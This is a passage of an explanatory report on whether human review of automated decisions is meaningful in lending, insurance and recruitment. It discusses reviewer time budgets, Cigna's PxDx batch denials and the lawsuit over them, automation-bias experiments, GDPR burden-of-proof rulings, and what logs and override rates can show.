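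The second reviewer can take a meaningful part in the decision, but still has to read and understand the figures. Someone who believes that the software has already checked for typing errors may take 28455,0 as proof that the applicant lied. A careful reviewer would compare the amount with the payslip and, if it was still unclear, ask the applicant. They would not clear the flag just because the digits match, since a person who inflated their income on purpose could also blame a misplaced comma.

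## How much time each decision gets

A reviewer may need two or three minutes to compare a suspicious income figure with a payslip. If the lender's schedule allows 30 seconds, the reviewer's authority, training and well-designed screen make little difference.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority says in its consultation text that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention will be. It sets no minimum, because "there is no ideal time unit" and the time needed depends on the context. It adds that a decision with less far-reaching consequences may need less time. However, consequences are an imperfect guide to the time needed, since a serious decision can depend on a single date and a minor one can require reading a long file.

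The final Dutch guidance requires "manageable workloads", according to Digital Policy Alert. In its press release on the guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that time constraints on an employee can affect the outcome. The ICO does not list time among the criteria in its draft, but it expects reviewers to consider the relevant data in every decision, so they need at least enough time to read those data.

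The GDPR, the UK's Article 22A, California's ADMT regulations and Colorado's 2026 act do not set a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be easy to check, but a reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open, and it would be too long for some decisions and too short for others. An examiner therefore has to find out how long a particular kind of decision takes and compare that with the time the organisation allows.

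### The capacity calculation

Staffing records are enough for a first estimate. Suppose a lender's six reviewers each work 6.5 hours a day and together decide 900 cases a day. They have 39 hours, or 2,340 minutes, which is an average of 2.6 minutes a case.

That figure holds only if reviewers do nothing else. If each spends half an hour on breaks and an hour on meetings, training and colleagues' questions, five hours remain. Absences and busy days reduce the time further.

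| Situation | Reviewer minutes | Cases | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers, 6.5 hours each | 2,340 | 900 | 2 min 36 s |
| Six reviewers, 5 hours each after breaks and other duties | 1,800 | 900 | 2 min |
| The same, with one reviewer absent | 1,500 | 900 | 1 min 40 s |
| The same, on a day with 50% more cases | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1 min 7 s |

The examiner then needs to know how long a proper review takes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, using synthetic data if necessary. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 seconds to open the file, 90 seconds to read the application and the reasons for the score, 60 seconds to check the payslip and bank records, and 20 seconds to record the result. That is 3 minutes 10 seconds per case, or 2,850 minutes for 900 cases.

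Even in the best case in the table, the team is 510 minutes short. With five hours each, the six reviewers could read at most 568 of the 900 files this way, and the lender would need ten reviewers to read them all. If the team clears all 900 every day, the reviewers must be skipping something.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it produces an average. The team could spend one minute on each of 600 simple cases and 5.8 minutes on each of 300 difficult ones, and the average would still be 2.6 minutes. The calculation can show that a lender has too few staff to read every file fully, but not which files they left unread.

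### Cigna's PxDx system

The gap between the time available and the time needed can be far wider than in this example. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had adopted more than a decade earlier. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna used PxDx mainly for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars.

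Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Typically, a nurse screened the claim and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviewed it. This process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims. Cigna's PxDx system instead compared each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it, and marked the claim for denial if the patient's diagnosis was not on the list. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

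According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Even if the 1.2-second average is wrong, a doctor who worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had only about 9.5 seconds for each of those claims. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

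That medical director also signed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna said the test was not medically necessary, although it had confirmed the deficiency. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

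Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine.

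### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) allowed part of the case to continue. The patients alleged that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used PxDx to deny the claims. The court held that this reading, which let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language.

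The court also observed that, as alleged, doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At that stage the court had to accept the patients' factual allegations as true, so it made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The case did not involve a general law on automated decisions, but the court's reasoning is close to the European idea of a token review, because in both, signing the software's decision does not make it the signer's own.

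The US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their other claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed their cases. The remaining claims concern Cigna's duties as a plan administrator and California's unfair competition law.

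Cigna (2025) admitted in its answer to the complaint that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

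How long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, and what they looked at, is still in dispute. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients' request to proceed as a class action, and March 2027 for the last brief on it. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

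### California's SB 1120 and Arizona's HB 2175

The patients rely partly on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional to refuse or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues.

California's SB 1120, a 2024 act that took effect on 1 January 2025, bars an AI system, algorithm or "other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Because the act covers "other software tool", an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx is not an algorithm.

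SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. California does set deadlines for insurers' decisions, but these limit how long patients wait and may even encourage hurried reviews. The act affects review time only indirectly, by listing what the clinician has to consider. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but the act doesn't specify whether two minutes would be enough.

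Arizona followed with HB 2175, a 2025 act that took effect in July 2026. A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The word "individually" seems to rule out signing unread denials in batches, but the act does not set a minimum review time either.

### Common ways of handling high volumes

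An organisation with too many cases can hire more reviewers or take longer to decide, but many try to read fewer files instead. Suppose the lender's model recommends refusing 300 of the 900 applicants, and the six reviewers have the full 2,340 minutes.

| Arrangement | Files read | Minutes per file | Refusals nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every file | 900 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Review of refusals only | 300 | 7.8 | 0 |
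| Review of borderline scores only | 180, half of them refusals | 13 | 210 |
| Random check of 5% | 45 | 52 | About 285 |
| Batch approval without opening files | 0 | – | 300 |

The ICO's objection to spot checks, that nobody is involved in the unchecked decisions, applies to the random check. A 5% sample of the 900 decisions leaves 855 applicants with no review, even if the lender argues that the draft refers only to "ad hoc" checks and that its sample is systematic. The check could lead to real involvement if, whenever the sample revealed a problem, the lender held back all 900 decisions and had someone read the rest.

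Batch approval fails for the same reason if the reviewer has not looked at the individual cases. But a clerk who reads 50 files, notes a decision on each and then submits all 50 with one click has reviewed each one. The examiner should therefore ask what the clerk did before the click, and whether the software lets someone select a whole batch without opening the files.

Reviewing only the refusals is much better, because everyone the model would turn down gets a real review. But the 600 approvals are still solely automated, and a loan agreement has legal effects, so in the EU the lender needs an exception for them, such as the one for contracts. Approvals can also cause harm, for example when the applicant cannot afford the loan. SB 1120 is more lenient, since it bans software from denying, delaying or modifying care, but not from approving it.

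Reviewing only borderline scores directs reviewers' time to the cases in which the model's prediction is least certain, but it misses errors that put a score outside that range. If the model has attributed someone else's missed payments to an applicant, the score may be far below the borderline range, so no reviewer will see the file. In the example, 210 people receive a refusal that nobody has read. The lender can still use this arrangement if it treats those refusals as solely automated and meets the conditions for such decisions.

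### When a quick review is a real one

Speed alone can be a misleading measure of human involvement. An experienced clerk may need only ten seconds to see that an application lacks a required document, and a slower colleague may not decide any better. Cigna similarly argues in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on scientific evidence.

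This argument is sound if the decision depends on one or two facts that the reviewer can see at once, but it is weaker for medical necessity. A doctor adds almost nothing by checking whether a diagnosis code is on a list, because the software has already done that. Deciding whether this patient needed the test may require information in a file that the doctor has not opened. Still, the speed of the reviews does not show that the denials were wrong, and Cigna may have been entitled to refuse many of the mismatched claims.

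Decision time is strong evidence that a person did not review the case only when it is shorter than the task physically requires. If a file takes 20 seconds to open and the clerk decides in five, the clerk has not read it, however expert they are. Above that minimum, an examiner needs other evidence to tell whether the clerk judged the case quickly or did not judge it at all.

An examiner can check whether a clerk spends more time on harder cases. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on complete, consistent applications and six minutes on contradictory ones is probably reading them, while one who spends 40 seconds on everything may not be, even if their averages are similar. The examiner can also check whether the clerk opened the documents that mattered, and ask the clerk to explain a few recent decisions from the file.

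Another check is to give the same clerk some comparable cases without the score. If the clerk takes three minutes on these but 15 seconds when the score is visible, the clerk is probably relying mostly on the score. A good explanation on the screen may legitimately save some of that time, so the examiner should ask which steps the clerk left out.

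## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

A reviewer may have all the authority, knowledge, information and time that the law requires and still confirm a wrong result. The legal tests all depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision, not on how many mistakes that person finds. Lawmakers assume that someone who takes a real part will correct at least the serious errors.

Researchers have tested that assumption mainly by studying automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier describe as a comparatively old phenomenon, well documented in aviation. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a clerk misses a forged payslip in an application the software did not flag. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a clerk confirms a fraud flag even though the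 payslip in the file is genuine.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2022) makes the best-known case against human review in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions".

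The "meaningful" group matters most here because its documents contain roughly the same requirements as the Article 29 Working Party's. Green found three common requirements in them and argued that none works as intended. Reviewers must be free to override the system, but their overrides usually make the result worse. They must understand the system, but explanations often make people trust it more even when it is wrong. They must also weigh all the relevant information, but people tend to defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

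In one of Green's examples, police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them to be correct at three times the actual rate.

Green's article reviews other people's research, and several of the experiments it covers had lay participants make predictions online. How far its conclusion applies to a trained loan officer depends on what the individual studies measured.

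### Better predictions without better decisions

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested what happens when people receive a reasonably good score. They recruited 2,140 people in the US through an online work platform. About half considered government loans for home improvements, and the others whether to detain criminal defendants before trial. Some participants saw a risk score and some did not. The score was a percentage, with no recommended decision.

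If people reject more applicants after seeing a score, the score may have raised their estimate of the risk, or it may have made them less willing to accept the same risk. To separate these effects, Green and Chen asked a quarter of the participants to estimate the applicants' risks and the rest to make decisions about the same applicants. They could then compare how often participants rejected applicants with the same estimated risk.

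| Loan applications | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of the estimates (from 0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that matched what the borrower later did | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| Chance of rejection at an estimated risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

The score made participants' estimates of risk lower and more accurate. In Green and Chen's simulations, this change alone would have reduced the share of applicants rejected from 22.2% to 14.9%. The share instead rose to 23.2%, because participants also became more cautious about any given level of risk.

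In the pretrial setting, participants who saw the score detained fewer people overall, but they reacted more strongly to differences in risk. In the simulations, this change widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Participants didn't seem to notice the effect. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

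The participants were lay people in an online task that took about 19 minutes, so the figures cannot simply be applied to professional lenders. The result still raises a problem for the legal test. A loan officer affected in this way would probably count as meaningfully involved if they read every document, understood the score and were free to reject it. Yet the lender would turn down people whom the same officer would have accepted without the score, and no single refusal would look like a mistake. If the law promoting the loans was meant to help low-income applicants, the score would also weaken that policy without anyone deciding to do so.

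### Officials and advice that fits their expectations

Experiments with public officials give less support to the idea that people simply obey computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

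The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal may have made the civil servants more careful.

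The experiments compared advice from a computer with advice from a colleague, so they cannot show that officials are good at catching errors. An official who accepts bad advice equally often from both shows no automation bias by this measure but still makes the wrong decision.

Selten (2021) found a similar pattern among 124 Dutch police officers who received advice from a mock algorithm. The officers did not seem prone to automation bias, but they were likely to trust advice selectively, when it confirmed their own view. Such selective trust weakens human review. A clerk who already suspects self-employed applicants will find a false fraud flag on one of them convincing, and will question the software mainly when it clears such an applicant.

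### Biased recommendations in lending and recruitment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and could earn money if the chosen applicants performed well.

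The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide alone. Another 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The other 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.

Participants were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and participants overrode the fair AI's recommendations to suit such preferences.

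The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted towards each recommendation. Many reviewers get less warning and explanation than these professionals did. The result is a further reason to doubt that awareness protects against automation bias, although the warning was about discrimination.

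The participants' behaviour may be defensible, because the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones, at about 92% against 85%, so a person who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow them. Many employers create the same conflict between earning more and being fair. The EDPS also noted that these participants tended to put the company first.

In a more recent University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations suggested their race. The team simulated language model recommendations so that it could control the bias, which it based on its 2024 study of three common AI systems.

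The 528 participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates when they had no recommendation or a neutral one. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The effect was much stronger than the older Dutch experiments would suggest, but the tasks differed. The Dutch participants had evidence that contradicted the advice, whereas the American participants had to choose among equally good candidates, so they had no reason within any one case to reject the recommendation.

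The bias was visible only across many cases. A recruiter who looks at five CVs and accepts three sensible suggestions has made no obvious mistake, but 1,000 recruiters who do the same may exclude a whole group. Giving each recruiter more authority or time would not help much, because only comparing results across groups reveals this kind of error.

### Good advice rejected and bad scores corrected

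People also reject algorithmic advice that would have helped them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. But in six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, contrary to the usual expectation for decades. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

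Green also cites research on real decisions in several US jurisdictions, where judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release. Judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A regulator who looked only at how often these judges departed from the score would have found frequent independent judgment and missed the racial disparity.

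The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool scores the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show staff some wrong scores, and they did not know which ones.

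Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) used this fault to test whether staff could recognize wrong scores. Decisions as a whole moved closer to the tool's assessments after its introduction, so staff were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an earlier paper on the same fault, reported that staff were less likely to follow wrong scores even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

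Staff in Allegheny County faced an obstacle similar to that of the Polish counsellors, but they were more willing to overcome it. One likely reason is that they heard or read the allegations as well as seeing the score, so they had information of their own. The county also told them openly that they had full discretion.

The study covers one agency, and although staff agreed less often with wrong scores, they did not necessarily catch all of them. Still, the study shows that "unable" is too strong a description of reviewers. Green mentions the Allegheny finding but gives more weight to the many studies with the opposite result. That is fair if the claim is that a legislature cannot generally rely on reviewers to catch errors. It is less fair to an office that has checked that its staff use evidence the software lacks.

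### When the system is more accurate than its reviewers

Veale and colleagues argue that when a system outperforms people, routinely disagreeing with it does harm, and they conclude that decisions made with such a system are always solely automated. A calculation helps to separate these two claims.

Suppose a model decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 400 (4%) wrong. A reviewer who reverses 300 decisions at random will correct about 12 mistakes and create about 288 new ones. Veale and colleagues are therefore right that disagreement for its own sake does harm, and a lender should not give its reviewers an override quota.

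Assuming that a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally bad, a reviewer improves the results only if more than half of the reversals are correct. Before the reviewer opens a file, the odds that the model got it wrong are 1 to 24, so the reviewer needs evidence that is more than 24 times as likely to appear in a file the model got wrong as in one it got right. A payslip that reveals a misplaced comma easily meets this standard, but a vague feeling about the applicant doesn't. If the model got only 1% of files wrong, the evidence would have to be more than 99 times as likely. A better model therefore leaves less room for useful disagreement, though still some.

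Rare disagreement does not show that a decision was solely automated. Veale and colleagues seem to assume that a person's input is meaningful only if they disagree routinely. Green similarly reads the European guidance as a warning that decisions count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a clerk who checks 10,000 decisions and reverses the 100 that contain clear mistakes overrides only 1% of them and still has the "actual influence" that the Working Party asked for.

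Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, and that organisations ask people to judge systems they bought because the systems predict better than people. Reviewers who mostly see correct results also get little practice in recognising wrong ones. A lender can reasonably ask its clerks to look for wrong data, circumstances missing from the data and forged documents, but it should not expect them to improve on the model's estimate of how likely a typical borrower is to default.

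### Which remedies work

A remedy can help reviewers catch more errors and still make decisions worse. Suppose a lender's system gets 40 of 1,000 results wrong. Before training, reviewers correct ten of these and wrongly reverse five sound results, which leaves 35 errors. After a course that urges them to be sceptical, they correct 20 but wrongly reverse 30, which leaves 50. If the lender counted only the corrected errors, it would think the course had doubled its reviewers' effectiveness.

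Asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's output is one of the better-supported measures. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with an algorithm, but does not say by how much. One of these studies, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), compared several ways of presenting a risk score for pretrial release and lending. Some improved participants' predictions, but participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions under any of them. Deciding first may therefore protect a reviewer's independent view without helping the reviewer judge whether to keep it.

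Explanations seem to help reviewers less than regulators' guidance might suggest. According to Green, studies found that explanations did not help people make better use of predictions and sometimes increased trust in wrong ones. In one study, people who could see how a model worked were less able to detect and correct its errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that explanations make people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it is correct.

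Explanations can still help a loan officer who can compare them with the evidence, as with the misplaced comma. But many show only how much each factor counted, so before relying on its own explanations, a lender should test whether they help reviewers find errors.

Green reports that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants took a test of their unconscious associations before looking at any CVs, according to HCAMag. That is a useful reduction for a short exercise, but most of the effect of the biased recommendations remained, and the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last through months of ordinary work. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends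 giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, though the experiment did not test this.

Sargeant and colleagues examined two newer ideas that use the model's own uncertainty. The system can withhold an uncertain prediction, so that the reviewer decides without it, or show the prediction with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

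*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both outcomes a 50% chance. If a lender sets the threshold at 0.9, the system treats a prediction as uncertain when the estimated chance of default is between about 32% and 68%.

Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are poorly represented in a model's data. Withholding uncertain predictions would therefore send more people from these groups to slower and less consistent human review, which Sargeant and colleagues think could amount to unlawful discrimination in the UK. They consider the warning flag legally safer but say it is unclear whether it improves decisions. Like a review of only borderline scores, the flag also misses cases where wrong data lead to a confident prediction.

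Planted errors have the least evidence behind them of any remedy. Researchers often give people deliberately bad advice to see how they respond, but none of the experiments described here tested whether reviewers become more careful once they know that their employer plants errors among their cases. The faulty scores in Allegheny County accidentally worked much like planted errors, because they let researchers see how staff treated wrong scores in ordinary work. Most organisations that rely on human review have never measured this.

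## Who must prove the review was real, and with what evidence

When an applicant who was refused a loan complains that nobody read the application, the lender may reply that a clerk did. The applicant has only the refusal to go on, because the lender holds the file and the login records and employs the clerk. If the applicant had to prove that the review was a formality, a lender would be better off keeping no records than keeping careful ones.

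### The controller's burden

The GDPR addresses this imbalance through the principle of accountability. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the regulation's basic principles, including lawful and fair processing, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 requires it to take measures to ensure, and be able to demonstrate, that its processing complies with the GDPR as a whole.

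The CJEU applied these articles to the burden of proof on 14 December 2023, in case C-340/21. In July 2019 the media had reported that someone had hacked Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data from its systems. The breach affected more than six million people, one of whom sued for 1,000 leva (about €510). The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

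The CJEU held that the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. It found "a rule of general application" in Articles 5(2), 24 and 32, and applied it to claims for damages. It reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effectiveness.

Article 32 concerns only data security, so the judgment does not directly settle who must prove that a clerk's review was real. But the Court has also relied on Article 5(2) outside data security. Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities*, a law firm's note on an earlier ruling, reports that a tax authority had to be able to show that it collected no more data than it strictly needed.

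Those duties certainly applied to the two authorities, whereas a lender might deny that Article 22 applies. Even then, the applicant does not seem to have to prove first that the decision was solely automated. A solely automated refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the lender must be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful. It would therefore have to prove either the exception or the clerk's involvement. A court may still want some initial sign of automation from the applicant, such as a refusal that arrived seconds after the application.

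In a claim for damages, the lender has to prove what it did, and the applicant has to prove that the infringement caused damage.

In the Bulgarian judgment, the CJEU also held that a court must examine how the controller applied its measures and what effect they had in practice, not just how it intended to meet its obligations. If the same approach applies to human review, a manual instructing clerks to read every file proves little without evidence that they did. The Court also held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate. Similarly, a clerk who misses one mistake has not necessarily performed a token review, and the lender should have a chance to show what the clerk did.

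The UK GDPR contains the same accountability duty, although CJEU judgments after 2020 do not bind British courts. US claimants often have less help, and some patients who sued Cigna lost because they did not rebut the insurer's evidence. Colorado's proposed presumption of material influence would be closer to the European position.

### How a regulator's inquiry differs from one person's claim

A regulator can examine the whole process. The CJEU's *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Court electronic mailbox)* (2023) quotes a passage of the GDPR's preamble under which controllers should keep records of their processing and give them to the supervisory authority on request. The authority can then compare thousands of decisions and question the people who made them. Some problems are visible only on this scale, such as a clerk who spends the same few seconds on every file for a month.

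An applicant who sues usually knows about only one decision. In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU explained that national law determines what evidence a court may consider, but that those rules must not make GDPR rights excessively difficult to exercise. The Court held that an expert report is neither always necessary nor sufficient. It also thought that a recent review by an independent authority could make such a report unnecessary, so a regulator's findings about a lender might later save an applicant the cost of an expert.

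However, a finding about the whole process does not prove that a person genuinely reviewed a particular decision. If a regulator concludes that clerks genuinely reviewed 95% of a lender's refusals, a particular applicant may still be among the other 5%. The lender therefore needs records of individual decisions as well as figures for the whole process.

### What an access request can reveal

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and, for solely automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. The leading case on the second right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the CJEU decided on 27 February 2025. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient.

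The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

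The right to information about an automated decision is less useful to someone who suspects a token human review. The Court linked the right to solely automated decisions, so a lender can reply that a clerk decided and the right does not apply. The applicant then needs evidence of automation to get information about it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. The Austrian court rejected the denial because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores. That argument comes from SCHUFA, but an applicant may not know how heavily a lender relies on a score.

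Applicants have a right to a copy of their data even if Article 22 does not apply. They can use this right to ask for the score, the data behind it and any notes in which the clerk assessed the application. If the lender produces a score but no notes, the applicant can ask a regulator or court to consider whether anyone read the file, though the lack of notes does not prove that nobody did.

A lender cannot easily refuse an access request as abusive. Lexgo's *GDPR access rights under scrutiny* reports that the CJEU ruled on 19 March 2026 that controllers may refuse even a first request on this ground. However, the controller must prove that the person intended to create the conditions for compensation artificially, and the threshold is high.

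### The records that count and how they can mislead

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The part that the organisation planned for reviewers, and at which stage | It may be outdated, or its author may never have watched a review |
| Procedures | Permission to depart from the output, and the steps reviewers should follow | Staff may work differently |
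| Training records | That reviewers had a chance to learn how the system works and where it fails | Attendance does not prove understanding |
| Time logs | Which files reviewers opened, and for how long | A file can stay open unread, or the reviewer may have read it in another program |
| Written reasons | What the reviewer considered in a particular case | Reviewers can paste stock phrases, and software can draft the reasons |
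| Changed outcomes | That reviewers can depart from the output and sometimes do | The number depends on how often the system is wrong |
| Complaints | Mistakes that the organisation missed | Many people never complain |
| Reviewers' testimony | What reviewers do in practice, and what stops them from doing more | They may fear their employer or defend their own work |

The GDPR requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Dutch Data Protection Authority expects the assessment to record how far humans are involved in the decision and at what stage. It also recommends testing a system with reviewers before launch and adding the results to the assessment. The tests could show, for example, how much time reviewers need and what knowledge they lack. Such results would be useful evidence because they come from people doing the work.

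Many assessments contain much less. The ICO's *DPIAs*, a chapter on data protection impact assessments in its 2026 recruitment report, found that several employers had no assessment and others had signed off incomplete ones. One assessment consisted largely of yes-or-no answers, and a single member of the legal team had written, reviewed and approved it. Another employer used AI to score chatbot interviews and decide whom to invite to the next stage, but answered "unsure" when asked in its assessment whether Article 22 covered this. That assessment could hardly help the employer prove that a person had made the decisions.

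Procedures and training records predate the decision, and staff may not follow the procedures or their training, as with the hiring manager in the ICO's red, amber and green example.

A record from the time of the decision is usually better evidence. The ICO advises organisations to record how the human was involved in the decision, but doesn't prescribe a form. In the case of the misplaced comma, a clerk could write "reviewed and agreed" after seeing only the score, but could hardly write "payslip shows 2845,50, form shows 28455,0, entry corrected" without opening the payslip. If the longer note takes an extra 15 seconds, a team with 900 cases a day needs another 225 minutes a day, which the lender has to staff for.

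An examiner should check the clerk's notes against the logs. If a note mentions three documents but the clerk opened none of them, the text probably came from software or a template. Missing notes are harder to interpret because a busy clerk may have read the file and written nothing. The same difficulty arises in immigration cases.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority also wants organisations to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. A low number is weak evidence that there are no problems, because people may not know that software played a part in the decision. The ICO's *Key findings*, an overview of the recruitment report, notes that many employers did not think they were making automated decisions and so did not fully inform candidates about them. The share of reviews that succeed does not give the system's error rate either. If 40 rejected loan applicants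 ask for a review and 15 succeed, the lender cannot conclude that 37.5% of all refusals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to ask.

According to the law firm blog Data Protection Report, a 2019 ICO blog post said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated. Routine agreement is therefore a reason to look for other evidence. A clerk who has confirmed 500 recommendations in a row can still use notes and logs to show careful reading.

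### What an override rate can prove

The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes counting how often reviewers reject an output as a simple method that can serve as a starting point for further investigation. This gives the override rate, which is easy to misread.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and reviewers override 20 of them, a rate of 0.2%. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewers corrected at most 20 of 500 errors. But if only 0.2% are wrong, the same 20 overrides could have corrected every error.

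| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 | Most that 20 overrides could have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4% |
| 1% | 100 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100%, but at least 10 of the overrides would be wrong |

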